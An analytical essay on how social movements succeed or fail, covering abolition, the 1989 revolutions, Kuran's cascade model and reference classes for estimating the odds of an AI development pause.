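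Some sociologists argue that scholars should distinguish a movement's *victory* from its lasting *success*. A movement wins a victory when it gets what it wants from its immediate target, such as a legislature or an employer. It achieves lasting success when enough of the other people and institutions with a stake in the matter come to accept the change. A movement that concentrates on beating its target can make enemies of these others, who may later undo the victory or leave the movement worse off than before.

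Two campaigns by American students in 2015 illustrate the distinction. At the University of Missouri, Black students protesting racism on campus won the resignation of the university's president after a hunger strike and a threatened boycott by the football team. Two years later the university had fewer new Black students than before the protests, and by 2018 its state funding had fallen by almost 20 percent. Students at Yale also won key demands, including a new name for a college that had honoured a defender of slavery. But they and the administration agreed on a procedure for reviewing such names that most alumni and other students accepted, and no comparable backlash followed.

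This is suggestive but hardly a controlled experiment, since Yale is rich and private, while Missouri depended on a legislature that already disliked it.

Prohibition partly fits the distinction. Many people who disliked saloons had expected to keep their beer and wine, but Congress defined an intoxicating drink as anything with more than half a percent of alcohol. This was stricter than some of the temperance movement's sympathisers wanted, and the movement probably lost some of their support. Ratification by 46 states had looked like a broad consensus, but rural districts were overrepresented in many state legislatures. Congress later sent repeal to elected state conventions instead of the legislatures.

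Explaining a victory's survival by its broad acceptance is circular if the only evidence of that acceptance is that the victory lasted. Evidence collected before anyone knows the outcome avoids this problem. In 2001 Americans opposed same-sex marriage by 57 to 35 percent, and by 2017 they supported it by 62 to 32. That shift is a reason, though not a guarantee, to expect same-sex marriage, Elmore's favourite precedent, to last longer than Prohibition did.

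Temperance also may not have failed as completely as its reputation suggests. Until about the 1970s, Americans seem to have drunk less per head than they did before the First World War. A campaigner who mainly wanted less drunkenness might have thought the century's work worthwhile, but one who wanted to end the alcohol trade had lost.

### Defeats that might be victories still to come

Esperanto speakers call the day when everybody will use their language the *fina venko*, or final victory. People who work towards it often leave open what would count as achieving it, and they set no date. In 1980, a group of younger speakers at a congress in Rauma, Finland, proposed giving up the idea, arguing that Esperanto would probably always be a minority language and that its culture was worth developing anyway. The two camps have disagreed ever since, and no event so far could have settled the dispute,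 because someone who believes in the final victory can always reply that it has not come yet.

The single taxers can say the same. *Why the Idea of a Single Tax Refuses to Die*, from the advocacy group Common Ground USA, concedes that the political side of George's movement largely fell apart. But the idea still has advocates, and several countries tax land in some form. Opponents of vivisection can point out that the Labour Party won the 2024 British election on a manifesto that promised to work towards phasing out animal testing. Any of these causes may still win, as Chartism did after its defeat.

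The claim that lost causes later win then becomes impossible to refute, because its believers count victories as confirmation and assume that defeated causes will win eventually. A claim that fits every possible result gives no reason to expect one result over another, so in the terms of the earlier calculations, its likelihood ratio is always 1.

Even when a researcher counts honestly, the success rate depends heavily on how unresolved causes are treated. Suppose that of 100 old causes, 10 have won, 30 have disbanded and 60 are still campaigning. Leaving out the 60 gives a success rate of 25 percent. Counting them as losses gives 10 percent, and counting them as future victories gives 70 percent.

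Medical statisticians have the same difficulty when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. A simple version of their solution is to divide the number of victories by the years of campaigning instead of by the number of causes. Suppose the 100 causes have campaigned for a total of 4,000 years. Ten victories would then mean a 0.25 percent chance of winning each year. At that rate, a cause that campaigns for 50 years has about a 12 percent chance of winning, and one that campaigns for a century has about a 22 percent chance.

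The method assumes that a cause's annual chance of winning stays the same, which is doubtful because causes with good prospects tend to win early, so the remaining ones tend to be weaker. Still, it uses the 60 unresolved causes without assuming how they will end.

By the same arithmetic, a cause with a one in 1,000 chance of winning each year is more likely than not to win within 700 years, if anyone keeps it going that long, and is practically certain to win given unlimited time. A hopeful campaigner and a gloomy expert could therefore agree that the cause will eventually win and still disagree about whether any of its present supporters will live to see it.

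A claim about lost causes can be tested only if it comes with a time limit, for example "at least a tenth of them win within 50 years". The limit should apply to victories as well. Otherwise pessimists could make the same move in reverse and call every victory a defeat still to come, citing Prohibition and *Roe v. Wade*. (Some causes have a deadline of their own, as AI safety may.)

### Does history favour just causes?

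Many people find it natural that abolition won, because slavery was wrong. Martin Luther King liked to say that the arc of the moral universe is long but bends toward justice. In *These Progressive Ideas Flopped. They're Still Dangerous*, written shortly before the 2024 American election, Oren Cass, chief economist at the conservative think tank American Compass, replies that "what the moral universe's long arc really has is survivorship bias". He argues that the civil rights movement and the New Deal's worker protections are in every history book because they succeeded and made the country better, while people have forgotten the many progressive ideas that failed. As a result, he says, young activists come to believe that whatever radical idea they take up next will one day be common sense.

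This is the problem of the drowned sailors again, and Cass is right about it. But another bias affects which causes people call just. If Elmore is right that most people take their moral opinions from their culture, a movement that wins also changes the standards by which later generations judge it.

If 20 great moral disputes were settled by coin toss, and after each one children grew up approving of whichever side had won, their descendants would conclude that the just side had won every time. They would conclude the same if justice did help causes win, so they could not tell from this record whether it does.

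Real people do sometimes condemn a movement that won. In the early twentieth century, many progressive reformers supported eugenics, the attempt to improve the population by controlling who had children. More than 30 American states passed laws allowing compulsory sterilisation, the Supreme Court upheld one in 1927, and doctors sterilised over 60,000 people. Few Americans now defend these policies. Eugenics had expert support and legal victories, but people rarely mention it in speeches about the arc of history.

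Cass makes a related mistake in the other direction when he describes the failures as ideas that turned out to be "not ahead of their time but simply foolish". Some certainly were, but losing does not show that an idea was foolish. In the 1830s the Cherokee resisted expulsion from their land in the American South, a cause that failed but that hardly anyone would now call foolish. They won a case in the Supreme Court in 1832, and more than 15,000 of them signed a petition against the treaty that gave the land away. In 1838 soldiers drove them out anyway, and thousands died.

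The best reply to the bias is that people can defend some reforms, such as ending the slave trade, without mentioning who won. Enslaved people said that they suffered and wanted to be free. Olaudah Equiano, who had been enslaved, described the slave ships in a book published in 1789, 18 years before Britain banned the trade. Slaveholders would not have accepted for themselves what they did to others. These reasons would be just as good if Parliament had never banned the trade.

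Growing up after abolition won probably helps explain why people today find such reasons so convincing. It can't be the whole explanation, because Equiano persuaded many readers who had grown up with the slave trade. The idea that pain is bad for the person in pain is also much older than abolition, and slaveholders relied on it whenever they used a whip.

One can reasonably be confident that slavery was wrong without believing that just causes tend to win. To find out whether they do, a historian would have to decide which causes were just without considering their outcomes, then count how many won. The list would include the Cherokee cause as well as abolition.

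The abolitionist preacher Theodore Parker, from whom King took the image of the arc, published it in 1853, when more than three million people were enslaved in the United States. He admitted that he could see only a small part of the curve and relied on his conscience for the rest, so he was not generalising from famous victories. He died in 1860, before emancipation. Frances Power Cobbe edited his collected works and then spent almost 30 years trying to abolish vivisection. People still disagree about whether her cause was just. If Britain ever bans animal experiments, schoolbooks will probably present her as a pioneer whose victory was inevitable.

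## Abolition and 1989 beside similar efforts that failed

When two campaigns made the same demand, or faced the same government some years apart, there are fewer possible reasons for their different results. Comparing them is therefore more useful than comparing abolition with the single tax or Esperanto, which differ from it in so many ways that the comparison cannot explain why only abolition won. Both abolition and the revolutions of 1989 can be compared with similar efforts that failed.

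### Petitions that changed no law

Lourenço da Silva Mendonça, a member of the royal family of Ndongo in what is now Angola, arrived in Rome in 1684 with a petition against slavery. He spoke for brotherhoods of black Catholics, and told the pope's officials that owners tortured enslaved people and kept fellow Christians in bondage for life. The cardinals took him seriously, and in 1686 the Holy Office, which ruled on doctrine, condemned a list of common abuses, including the enslavement of Africans by force or fraud. But Rome could not make the traders obey, and the trade kept growing.

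In 1688, four settlers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, wrote a protest against slavery to their fellow Quakers, some of whom owned slaves, asking whether they would like to be sold into slavery themselves. The local meeting thought the matter too weighty to decide and passed it to a regional meeting, which passed it to the yearly meeting, which declined to give a judgement. Philadelphia's Quakers did not forbid members to own slaves until 1776. The Germantown protest was forgotten until 1844, when American abolitionists had good reason to look for forerunners.

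Mendonça and the Germantown settlers used arguments that British campaigners would repeat a century later, so better arguments can't account for the British success. But the earlier appeals went to the pope and to Quaker meetings, which had moral authority but no control over the slave trade, while the British campaigners appealed to Parliament, which could ban British ships from it.

That explanation fails for a petition against the slave trade that British Quakers sent to Parliament in 1783. Lord North, then a leading minister, praised their humanity but said the trade had become necessary to almost every nation in Europe. Five years later, Parliament received about 100 petitions against the trade, including one from Manchester with more than 10,000 names. Some of the same campaigners were making the same demand of the same legislature.

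In between, the London committee had combined the Quakers' money and contacts with the work of Anglicans such as Thomas Clarkson, who toured the slave ports collecting evidence. This suggests that organisation mattered. But the public may also have been unusually receptive by 1788, and historians disagree about why.

### Was British abolition a lucky accident?

Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Moral Capital* (2006), traced the British abolition movement to the American War of Independence. During the dispute, British writers mocked colonists who demanded liberty while owning slaves, and the colonists answered that British merchants had sold them the slaves. Condemning slavery became a way to claim moral superiority. After the war, a campaign against the slave trade was useful to Britons who wanted to restore their defeated country's reputation. Independence had also taken many of the empire's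 slaveholders out of British politics. Brown thought the movement was in important respects an accident that might easily never have happened.

The philosopher William MacAskill relied on Brown in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He argued that the end of slavery was not inevitable and that, if the abolitionists had failed, slavery might plausibly still be legal and widespread.

An older theory held that Britain gave up the slave trade when its sugar colonies stopped being profitable. In *Econocide* (1977), the historian Seymour Drescher argued that the trade and the colonies were still valuable in 1807, so Parliament acted against the country's economic interest when it abolished the trade that year. If he is right, economics did not make abolition inevitable.

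But Drescher gives the American defeat much less weight than Brown does. He points out that mass petitioning began several years after the war, during peace and growing prosperity, and was strongest in fast-growing northern towns such as Manchester. He explains it by long-standing features of British life, including a habit of petitioning, a lively provincial press and a network of voluntary associations. These would have existed without the war, so a British movement of some kind looks more likely than it does in Brown's account.

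The Netherlands was rich, commercial, largely Protestant and highly literate, but it never had a large anti-slavery movement. This is hard to reconcile with the view that modern commerce was enough to produce one. The Dutch government gave up the slave trade in 1814 under British pressure and kept slavery in its American colonies until 1863.

The best evidence that abolition was not a lucky accident comes from outside Britain. Enslaved people in Haiti freed themselves. The rulers of Prussia, Austria and Russia abolished serfdom between 1807 and 1861, largely because they feared it weakened their states, and no mass movement like the British one forced them to. Almost every government in the Americas ended slavery between the 1770s and the 1880s. So many abolitions in about a century suggest a common cause, such as the growth of industry or the rising cost of putting down revolts. But they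 were not independent, since Britain used treaties and its navy to push other countries out of the slave trade. Industry also does not rule out forced labour, which Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union used on a vast scale.

British abolition offers a useful lesson about persistence only if the campaigners' persistence made a large difference under conditions that other causes can expect to meet, and historians have not shown that. If abolition was a lucky accident, a similar campaign would probably fail in a rerun of history, and if deep economic forces made it inevitable, the campaigners would have won without decades of effort.

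### France abolished slavery twice

In 1788 French reformers founded the Society of the Friends of the Blacks, modeled on the London committee. It had fewer than 200 members, mostly prominent Parisians, and did not try to collect mass petitions. Yet France abolished slavery in its colonies in February 1794, 39 years before the British Parliament passed its emancipation act.

The society deserves little credit for emancipation, because it had more or less ceased to function by then. The enslaved people of Saint-Domingue, the colony that became Haiti, had been in revolt since 1791, and British and Spanish troops had invaded. French officials there proclaimed emancipation in 1793 to keep the colony for France, and the government in Paris extended it to the rest of the empire. In 1802 Napoleon restored slavery because he decided it served France better. His troops forced people in Guadeloupe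 who had been free for eight years back into slavery. France did not permanently abolish slavery until 1848.

Britain's abolition of the slave trade lasted. When a peace treaty in 1814 allowed French merchants to resume the trade for five years, roughly 750,000 people in Britain signed petitions of protest within weeks. Britain had a large public ready to defend abolition, which France lacked.

A campaigner who compares Britain and France may be right that a movement should win over the public before it wins a law, but the two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show which difference mattered. France had a revolution, a European war, a slave uprising and a military dictator, while Britain had a stable parliament that paid slaveholders £20 million in compensation.

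### 1989 and the uprisings before it

Communist governments in Europe survived several challenges before they fell. Three countries appear twice in this table, once for a failed challenge and once for a successful one.

| Challenge | What Moscow did | What the country's own leaders did | Did communist rule survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| East Germany, June 1953 | Sent tanks against strikers | Lost control of many towns | Yes |
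| Hungary, autumn 1956 | Invaded | Joined the revolt under Imre Nagy | Yes |
| Czechoslovakia, 1968 | Invaded with its allies | Led the reforms themselves | Yes |
| Poland, 1981 | Demanded a crackdown but sent no troops | Imposed martial law | Yes |
| Poland, 1989 | Accepted the election result | Negotiated with Solidarity | No |
| China, June 1989 | Had no part in it | Sent the army into Beijing | Yes |
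| East Germany, autumn 1989 | Kept its troops in barracks | Prepared to use force, then held back | No |
| Czechoslovakia, November 1989 | Kept its troops in barracks | Had students beaten, then gave way | No |
| Romania, December 1989 | Stayed out | Fired on crowds until the army changed sides | No |

Wherever communist rule survived, somebody with enough troops was willing to use them. That is almost true by definition, so it is more useful to ask why nobody used enough force in Eastern Europe in the autumn of 1989.

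Courage and numbers don't explain why the movements of 1989 succeeded where earlier ones failed. About a million East Germans took part in the strikes and protests of 1953. Hungarians fought Soviet tanks in 1956, and around 2,500 of them died. Solidarity had more members in 1981 than when it won in 1989.

Soviet policy is a much better answer. Timothy Garton Ash, who witnessed several of the revolutions, describes in The New York Review of Books a telephone call in August 1989, when Solidarity was about to lead a government, between the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev and the head of Poland's communist party. According to the Polish leader's diary, Gorbachev told him that martial law was no longer possible and that Poland would have to find another way out. Gorbachev wanted Western trade and investment and did not want to risk them by supporting repression. He also believed that the changes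 would stop at the Soviet border. Years later, the historian Robert Conquest asked him whether he would have done the same had he known how it would end, and he replied, "Probably not."

Moscow's decisions alone don't explain two rows of the table. Minutes of a Soviet leadership meeting on 10 December 1981, released after the Cold War, show that the leaders did not intend to send troops to Poland even if Solidarity took power. Polish soldiers and police defeated the union three days later without Soviet troops. Poles did not know about the Soviet decision, and fear of an invasion probably helped the Polish government. In Romania, which had had no Soviet garrison since 1958, the government did open fire, and more than 1,000 people died. It fell because its own army abandoned it.

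Chinese soldiers killed protesters in Beijing on 4 June 1989, the day Solidarity won its election. Garton Ash thinks that European opposition leaders and reform-minded communists saw what a violent confrontation could look like and tried harder to avoid one. Tiananmen may therefore have contributed to the peaceful victories that people now contrast with it.

A massacre in Europe was a real possibility. On 9 October 1989 the East German authorities assembled 8,000 men in Leipzig, including police, soldiers and secret police, and told hospitals to prepare beds. Tens of thousands of people marched anyway, and the local authorities held back. If they had opened fire, Leipzig might now be counted among the defeats, even though the demonstrators would have shown the same courage and used the same methods.

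### How much did the dissidents matter?

The historian Stephen Kotkin thinks people give the dissidents too much credit. *Uncivil Society* (2009), by Kotkin and Gross, focuses on the communist officials of East Germany, Romania and Poland. Its title refers to these officials, in contrast to the "civil society" of independent groups that dissidents hoped to build. Kotkin calls civil society more a consequence of 1989 than a main cause of it, in a passage reproduced in the Far Outliers blog post *1989* (2023). He compares it to the bourgeoisie, whom historians long credited with the French Revolution although that class was mostly a product of it.

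Kotkin summarised his reasoning in an interview for Princeton University's *Perspective on* (2009). The intellectuals who were heroes in 1989 had been just as heroic in 1979 and 1985, and crowds had gathered before, yet communism had not fallen. Something else must therefore have changed. He names four things:

1. Communist governments had promised a better life than capitalism, and the West was plainly winning that competition.
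2. Officials had lost faith. Romania had fewer than 1,000 communists when communist rule began in the 1940s, but they were sure that history was on their side. By the 1980s the party establishments were enormous and no longer believed it. They had also borrowed heavily from the West to modernise their factories, and were taking out new loans to repay the old ones.
3. Gorbachev announced at the end of 1988 that Moscow would no longer guarantee these governments, although it still had more than 600,000 troops in the region.
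4. Street protests and other events then set off something like a run on a bank, in which people rush to withdraw their money because others are doing so.

China's leaders faced a million protesters, used force, and are still in power, which Kotkin takes as support for his view.

His argument about timing is sound, because something that stays the same cannot by itself explain a change. It can still be necessary for the change, though. If a hiker drops a lit match every day and starts a fire only in a drought, the drought explains when the fire started, but the match was still necessary.

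Debt is the weakest of Kotkin's causes. Garton Ash objects that states can live with heavy debts for a long time, and that East Germany could have lasted many years if Gorbachev had been willing to support it. Debt explains Romania even less well, because its government had paid off almost all of its foreign debt by the spring of 1989, at terrible cost to the population, and still fell that December.

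Garton Ash also rejects the comparison with a bank run, because people in a bank run have no organisation and no plan for a better bank. In Prague, 300,000 people chanted for Havel to become president, and Civic Forum, an opposition organisation only days old, helped turn the demonstrations into a nationwide strike. Garton Ash argues that a handful of isolated dissidents, some fresh from prison, can quickly give a movement leaders and demands once crowds appear. He calls Kotkin's claim that dissidents did not lead the Czechoslovak revolution "revisionism on stilts". The Nation's *History Didn’t Bring Down the Berlin Wall—Activists Did* also defends the protesters and stresses how much the demonstrations in one country encouraged those in the next.

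Kotkin and Garton Ash disagree less than the insults suggest. Kotkin makes an exception for Poland, where Solidarity was a mass organisation, and Garton Ash thinks it absurd to say that "the people" alone toppled a nuclear-armed empire. Either way, the dissidents' persistence did not create the opening. At most, it meant that somebody was ready to use it. That readiness is less useful to a cause whose opponents are not about to lose confidence.

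### Kuran's ten people

Hardly anyone saw the opening coming. A few months before the Berlin Wall fell, the economist Timur Kuran asked in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) why great revolutions take everyone by surprise and afterwards seem inevitable.

His main example was Iran. In September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, a CIA study found the shah's position very secure. In the spring of 1978 Ayatollah Khomeini, who was leading the opposition from exile, privately told his associates that the shah would survive. That May the empress asked who Khomeini was. Lenin made a similar mistake early in 1917, when he told an audience in Switzerland, weeks before the revolution began, that older people like him would not live to see the great explosion in Russia.

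Kuran's explanation is preference falsification, which means hiding one's real political views in public because of social or official pressure. In his model, each person weighs two things. One is the reward or punishment for taking a side in public, which depends on how many others are on that side. The other is the discomfort of pretending. Let *S* be the share of people who publicly oppose the government, and let *x* be a person's private view, from 0 for complete support of the government to 1 for complete opposition. The satisfaction from each public position is then:

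- siding with the government: *f*(1 − *S*) + *N*(1 − *x*)
- siding with the opposition: *F*(*S*) + *N*(*x*)

The functions *f* and *F* give the rewards of belonging to each camp, which grow with its size, and *N* gives the satisfaction of being honest. In the simplest case, where each function returns its input, the two options are equally rewarding when *S* = 1 − *x*. Someone whose private view is 0.8 will therefore join the opposition once 20 percent of the population has done so. Kuran calls this switching point the person's threshold.

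*Now out of Never* (1991) gives an example of ten people, each of whom will oppose the government publicly once a certain percentage of the group does. Their thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100. The person with a threshold of 0 opposes the government whatever happens, so public opposition stands at 10 percent. Nobody else will join at that level, and the government looks safe.

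If an unpleasant encounter with an official then lowers the second person's threshold from 20 to 10, she joins the opposition, which rises to 20 percent. That is enough for the third person to join, which raises it to 30 percent and brings in the fourth, and so on until nine of the ten are in opposition. Only the person with a threshold of 100 holds out, and the regime falls.

Kuran then raises the third person's threshold from 20 to 30 and changes nothing else. The same incident still brings the second person into the opposition, but the third now needs 30 percent and sees only 20, so the revolution stops at two people. The last society in the table below is invented, and its members are mostly content.

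| Society | Thresholds (percent) | Public opposition at first | After the second person's threshold falls by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kuran's first | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 90% |
| Kuran's second | 0, 20, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% | 20% |
| Contented | 0, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 10% | 10% |

An observer would see one person in ten protesting in all three places and could not tell which government was about to fall. Neither could the protesters, nor the person whose bad experience triggered the revolution. Afterward, people would feel safe describing grievances they had long hidden, and historians would have plenty of material to argue that the revolution had been inevitable.

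In a survey of East Germans in early 1990, a few months after the Wall fell, 76 percent said the revolution had surprised them completely, and only 5 percent said they had expected it. Even 5 percent may be too high, since people tend to overstate afterwards how much they foresaw.

### What the model does for Elmore's argument

Elmore and Kuran both think a change can seem impossible until it seems inevitable. Elmore thinks this happens because people forget how hopeless the change once looked. Kuran gives a different reason, and a good one: people could not see the support for the change because others were hiding their opinions. If he is right, experts who judge a movement's prospects by its visible support deserve little deference wherever people are afraid to speak.

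Before an uprising, a society whose people hide their anger looks as secure as one whose people are content. In *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*, a critique of theories like Kuran's, Tom Slee (2012) argues that nobody can diagnose preference falsification until an uprising has exposed it. He adds that Kuran has a lot to say about Soviet communism but nothing about fascist Europe in the 1930s, where no successful uprising revealed what people had really thought.

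Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 1,000 dictatorships and 20 of them will fall within a year. Of those 20, 16 look secure today, as do 882 of the 980 that will survive. A government that looks secure then has a 16 in 898 chance of falling, or 1.8 percent, compared with 2 percent for dictatorships in general. So looking secure is hardly evidence that a government will survive, as Kuran's theory implies. This gives Elmore's side a reason to ignore how permanent the government looks, but the odds that it will fall remain close to the general rate, which is only 2 percent in this example.

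Kuran also selects on the dependent variable, since all his historical cases are revolutions that happened. A fair test would include governments that observers expected to fall but that survived, such as Cuba's. The journalist Andres Oppenheimer published *Castro's Final Hour* in 1992, but Fidel Castro ruled until illness made him hand over power in 2006.

*When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?*, by Ian Lustick and Dan Miodownik, included failures, in a way, by turning Kuran's theory into a computer simulation. With some refinements, the model reproduced sweeping collapses of support, but only rarely. Lustick and Miodownik also studied how the likelihood of a collapse depends on how much people know about opinion in society as a whole, which Kuran had not examined.

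Slee also doubts the assumption that protest becomes safer as crowds grow. A government can ignore a small protest but not a huge one, and Tiananmen Square did not become safer as it filled. If he is right, some cascades will stop halfway, when the crowd is big enough to alarm the government but not big enough to overwhelm it.

Slee goes too far in claiming that there is never any sign of hidden discontent beforehand. Kuran cites surveys, published in 1983, of how people in five communist countries would have voted in free elections, and figures from a Leipzig institute that tracked the attitudes of young East Germans. Czechoslovakia's government also ran polls, and its bulletin of results carried a reminder to researchers not to show it to their friends. Someone with access to such figures could have made a better guess than someone watching the streets.

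Anonymous polls, which anybody in a democracy can commission, limit how far Kuran's model supports Elmore's favourite precedent, same-sex marriage. Polls recorded both its early unpopularity and the shift that followed. Some people had presumably been hiding their support, but most of the change seems to have come from people who changed their minds and from younger people who had never been opposed. Such change is slower than a cascade and much easier to predict.

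### Choosing cases before drawing lessons

Campaigners also use history to choose their methods, and they can find a precedent for almost any method. Those who favour disruption cite the Freedom Riders, who defied segregation on interstate buses in 1961. Those who favour patient local organising cite Ella Baker, who spent decades building up black activist groups. Lobbyists cite the Leadership Conference on Civil Rights, which worked on members of Congress to pass the Civil Rights Act. All three examples come from the civil rights movement, which used these methods at the same time, so we can't tell from its victory which of them worked, or whether any would have worked alone.

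The campaign group Extinction Rebellion illustrates the difficulty. Its founders tried very similar campaigns without success about a year before its launch in 2018, after which the group grew very quickly. Somebody who studied only one of these attempts would credit or blame its tactics for the result.

In *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?* (2019), Jamie Harris asked how much campaigners should rely on this kind of evidence. He wrote it for the Sentience Institute, which studies earlier social movements to advise animal advocates. He found that historians still disagree about what caused the First World War, after a century of work, and about which causes of the French Revolution mattered most. Some of this disagreement may arise because challenging an accepted explanation helps a scholar's career more than confirming it. Harris decided to put much less weight on most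 individual cases than he had before, and more on patterns that recur across countries, states or movements.

The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights for women in the US Constitution, needed ratification by 38 states but had only 35 by its 1982 deadline. The other 15 states make it possible to compare success and failure in the same campaign under similar conditions. The sociologists Sarah Soule and Susan Olzak compared the states and concluded that friendly politicians may not have mattered much, except in states that also had organisations campaigning for the amendment. A historian who studied only the states that ratified might well have praised the friendly politicians and missed this.

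Anyone can apply the same discipline on a smaller scale by deciding on the rules before looking at results. An organiser who wants to know whether disruptive protest helps to pass laws would first write down what counts as disruptive, what counts as winning, and how many years a campaign has to win. She would then take every campaign that fits from a list somebody else compiled for another purpose and, before checking who won, match each disruptive campaign with a similar one that avoided disruption. Writing down what result would change her mind would also help. Julia Galef recommends a related test in *The Scout Mindset*, which is to imagine that the same evidence supported the other side and ask how convincing it would seem.

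The organiser would need more pairs than most people expect. If disruption makes no difference and exactly one campaign in each pair wins, the disruptive one will still win half the time, so a single pair like Britain and France is weak evidence. With ten pairs, the disruptive campaign would win eight or more about 5 percent of the time by luck alone, so even eight wins out of ten would be only fairly good evidence.

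Harris warns that a pattern found in several movements may not hold in the next one. The organiser's matching can also mislead her, because campaigners often turn to disruption after gentler methods have failed, so their causes may have been harder to win from the start. She would have to match campaigns by how their prospects looked at the time.

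## What the historical record says about the odds of AI safety work

Anyone who compares AI safety with past campaigns has to define what winning would mean for AI safety. People in the field use "winning" for at least three different outcomes, and the history of social movements is relevant to only one of them.

### Three meanings of winning

A political victory would be a policy such as the treaty Elmore wants, under which governments pause AI development. A technical victory would be a reliable method for making AI systems that are more capable than people do what their makers intend. In the broadest sense, victory means that no catastrophe happens. That could result from a treaty or a technical method, but also from a stall in AI progress, luck, or a danger smaller than people feared.

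These outcomes don't always occur together. Governments could sign a pause that one of them secretly breaks, and researchers could find a good method that a careless company doesn't use. Suppose a campaigner gives a pause a 5 percent chance, and thinks humanity has a 95 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe with a pause and a 70 percent chance without one. Her overall estimate of the chance of avoiding catastrophe is then about 71 percent. If a speech about abolition convinced her that a pause was three times as likely as she had thought, her estimate would rise to about 74 percent. Those three points matter a great deal if the catastrophe would kill everyone, but most of her estimate doesn't depend on a pause.

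Social movements are no guide to whether the technical work will succeed. A campaign can only bring money and researchers to the problem, but whether a training method works depends on how AI systems behave. The fair comparison would be with hard research problems, including those nobody solved.

People inside the field have often mixed the political and technical meanings. *Have we already lost?*, an essay series from April 2026, describes what "victory" meant to many of them in mid-2024. They would buy time, mainly by getting companies to promise to slow down if their models passed certain danger points, use AI systems that were powerful, but not too powerful, to do research, and then turn that research into technical and policy solutions. The last step got the least thought. They assumed that nobody could halt AI development in the near future, so precedents for a mass movement winning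 a ban had little relevance to their plan.

The essays define losing as passing a point after which disaster is likely and out of the AI safety community's control. One reader objected that other people might still steer events. All of the community's plans can fail and the world can still avoid catastrophe.

### The reference class problem

Even for the political goal, someone has to choose which past cases a pause resembles. The English logician John Venn described the difficulty in 1866. He supposed that living in Madeira harmed nine in ten English people but helped nine in ten people with tuberculosis, and asked what an English person with tuberculosis should expect. Both statistics apply to this person, but they lead to opposite predictions.

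A pause on AI fits into several classes at once:

| Reference class | Why a pause might belong in it | Share that won |
|---|---|---|
| Social movements in general | Campaigners want to change what the public accepts | 4 to 16 percent in the two Wikipedia samples |
| Nonviolent mass campaigns against governments | The opponent is powerful and has a lot to lose | 51 percent since 1900, under 34 percent since 2010 |
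| All attempts to bring down a government, however small | The same, without assuming a mass following | Perhaps 1 percent, which is a guess |
| General-purpose technologies that a society tried to keep out | AI may spread through the whole economy, as electricity did | Close to zero in the long run |
| Lists of technologies that people held back | AI is risky, profitable and strategically useful | 100 percent, because only successes are on the lists |

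The last two rows cover the same kind of struggle, but their rates are as far apart as two rates can be. Someone who picks a reference class after deciding what she wants to believe can therefore get almost any rate she likes.

Some historical comparisons fit AI safety work better than others. A movement whose protests draw a couple of hundred people is too small to be counted among mass campaigns against governments. Regime change is also a poor match because a pause on AI needs governments to do something difficult together, whereas a revolution only needs one government to fall. Moral reform is closer, but Britain could ban its own slave trade without waiting for France, while a pause on AI would probably have to bind at least the United States and China.

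Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more similar but leaves fewer of them. The narrowest class, attempts to pause AI development by treaty, has one case, and its outcome is unknown.

### Technologies that people refused

Attempts to restrain a technology are the closest historical match to AI safety work. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, asked in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave* whether people had ever said no to a powerful technology. He looked mainly at general-purpose technologies, which spread through a whole economy. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out most of the world for more than two centuries, but both eventually gave way. He concluded that "proliferation is the default".

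His sample has a survivorship problem of its own. A technology counts as general-purpose because it spread everywhere, so a list of such technologies can't include one that people stopped early. In hindsight, abandoned technologies also tend to look as though they would never have worked. Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) argues that people delayed, abandoned or never built a surprising number of strategically promising technologies, although many contemporaries had thought them inevitable. Forgetting these cases makes restraint look rarer than it was.

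Later in 2023, a researcher who had taken part in AI protests answered Suleyman with a different list. The researcher looked for technologies that resembled AI in two ways. Profit or rivalry between states had driven their development, and people had opposed them out of fear of a catastrophe. Each also had to have attracted protest, which the researcher defined broadly enough to include open letters. After a few hours of reading on each case, the researcher estimated how many percentage points protest had added to the chance of the outcome:

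| Outcome | Points added by protest |
|---|---|
| Britain's tougher climate targets, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Europe's halt on approving new genetically modified crops, late 1990s | 30–50 |
| Ronald Reagan's move towards a nuclear freeze, 1980s | 20–40 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, a British geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power, 2011–2023 | 10–30 |
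| National bans on CFCs, the gases that damage the ozone layer, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Arms treaties that followed Reagan's move | 5–15 |
| Kazakhstan giving up nuclear weapons, early 1990s | 5–15 |
| Sweden giving up its nuclear weapons programme, late 1960s | 1–15 |
| Stricter international rules on CFCs, from 1990 | 1–10 |

The SCoPEx case shows how little opposition it can take to stop a project. Harvard researchers planned a test flight in northern Sweden as part of research into whether reflective particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. The flight would not have released any particles. In 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the region's indigenous people, and several environmental groups published a letter against it. About a month later the project's advisory committee put the flight on hold, and it never took place. But the campaigners were opposing a university,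 which cares about its reputation and had not invested billions in the idea.

More money was at stake in the German case. A 2010 law extended the lives of the country's nuclear plants and was expected to bring the energy companies about €73 billion in extra profit. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, huge protests broke out, the Greens threatened Angela Merkel's party in state elections, and her government reversed course within months. Europe turned against genetically modified crops without any disaster from the crops themselves. Opponents drew on alarm over mad cow disease and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and directed their anger at particular companies, above all Monsanto.

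In eight of the eleven rows, the middle of the estimated range is 30 points or lower, although every case ended in restraint. Sweden's leaders gave up the bomb partly because it was expensive and might have drawn the country into a war. In Kazakhstan, American money and technical help mattered a great deal. Protesters there had already forced the authorities to cancel 11 of the 18 nuclear tests planned for 1989, but closing a test site is easier than giving up an arsenal.

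An early version of these estimates overstated the effect of protests. The researcher had subtracted the chance of the outcome without protests from 100 percent, which assumes that the protests made the outcome certain. A reader pointed out the error. If Germany had a 40 percent chance of abandoning nuclear power without protests and a 55 percent chance with them, the protests added 15 percentage points, but the first method would have given 60. The corrected ranges are still one person's judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened in 2011 without the demonstrations.

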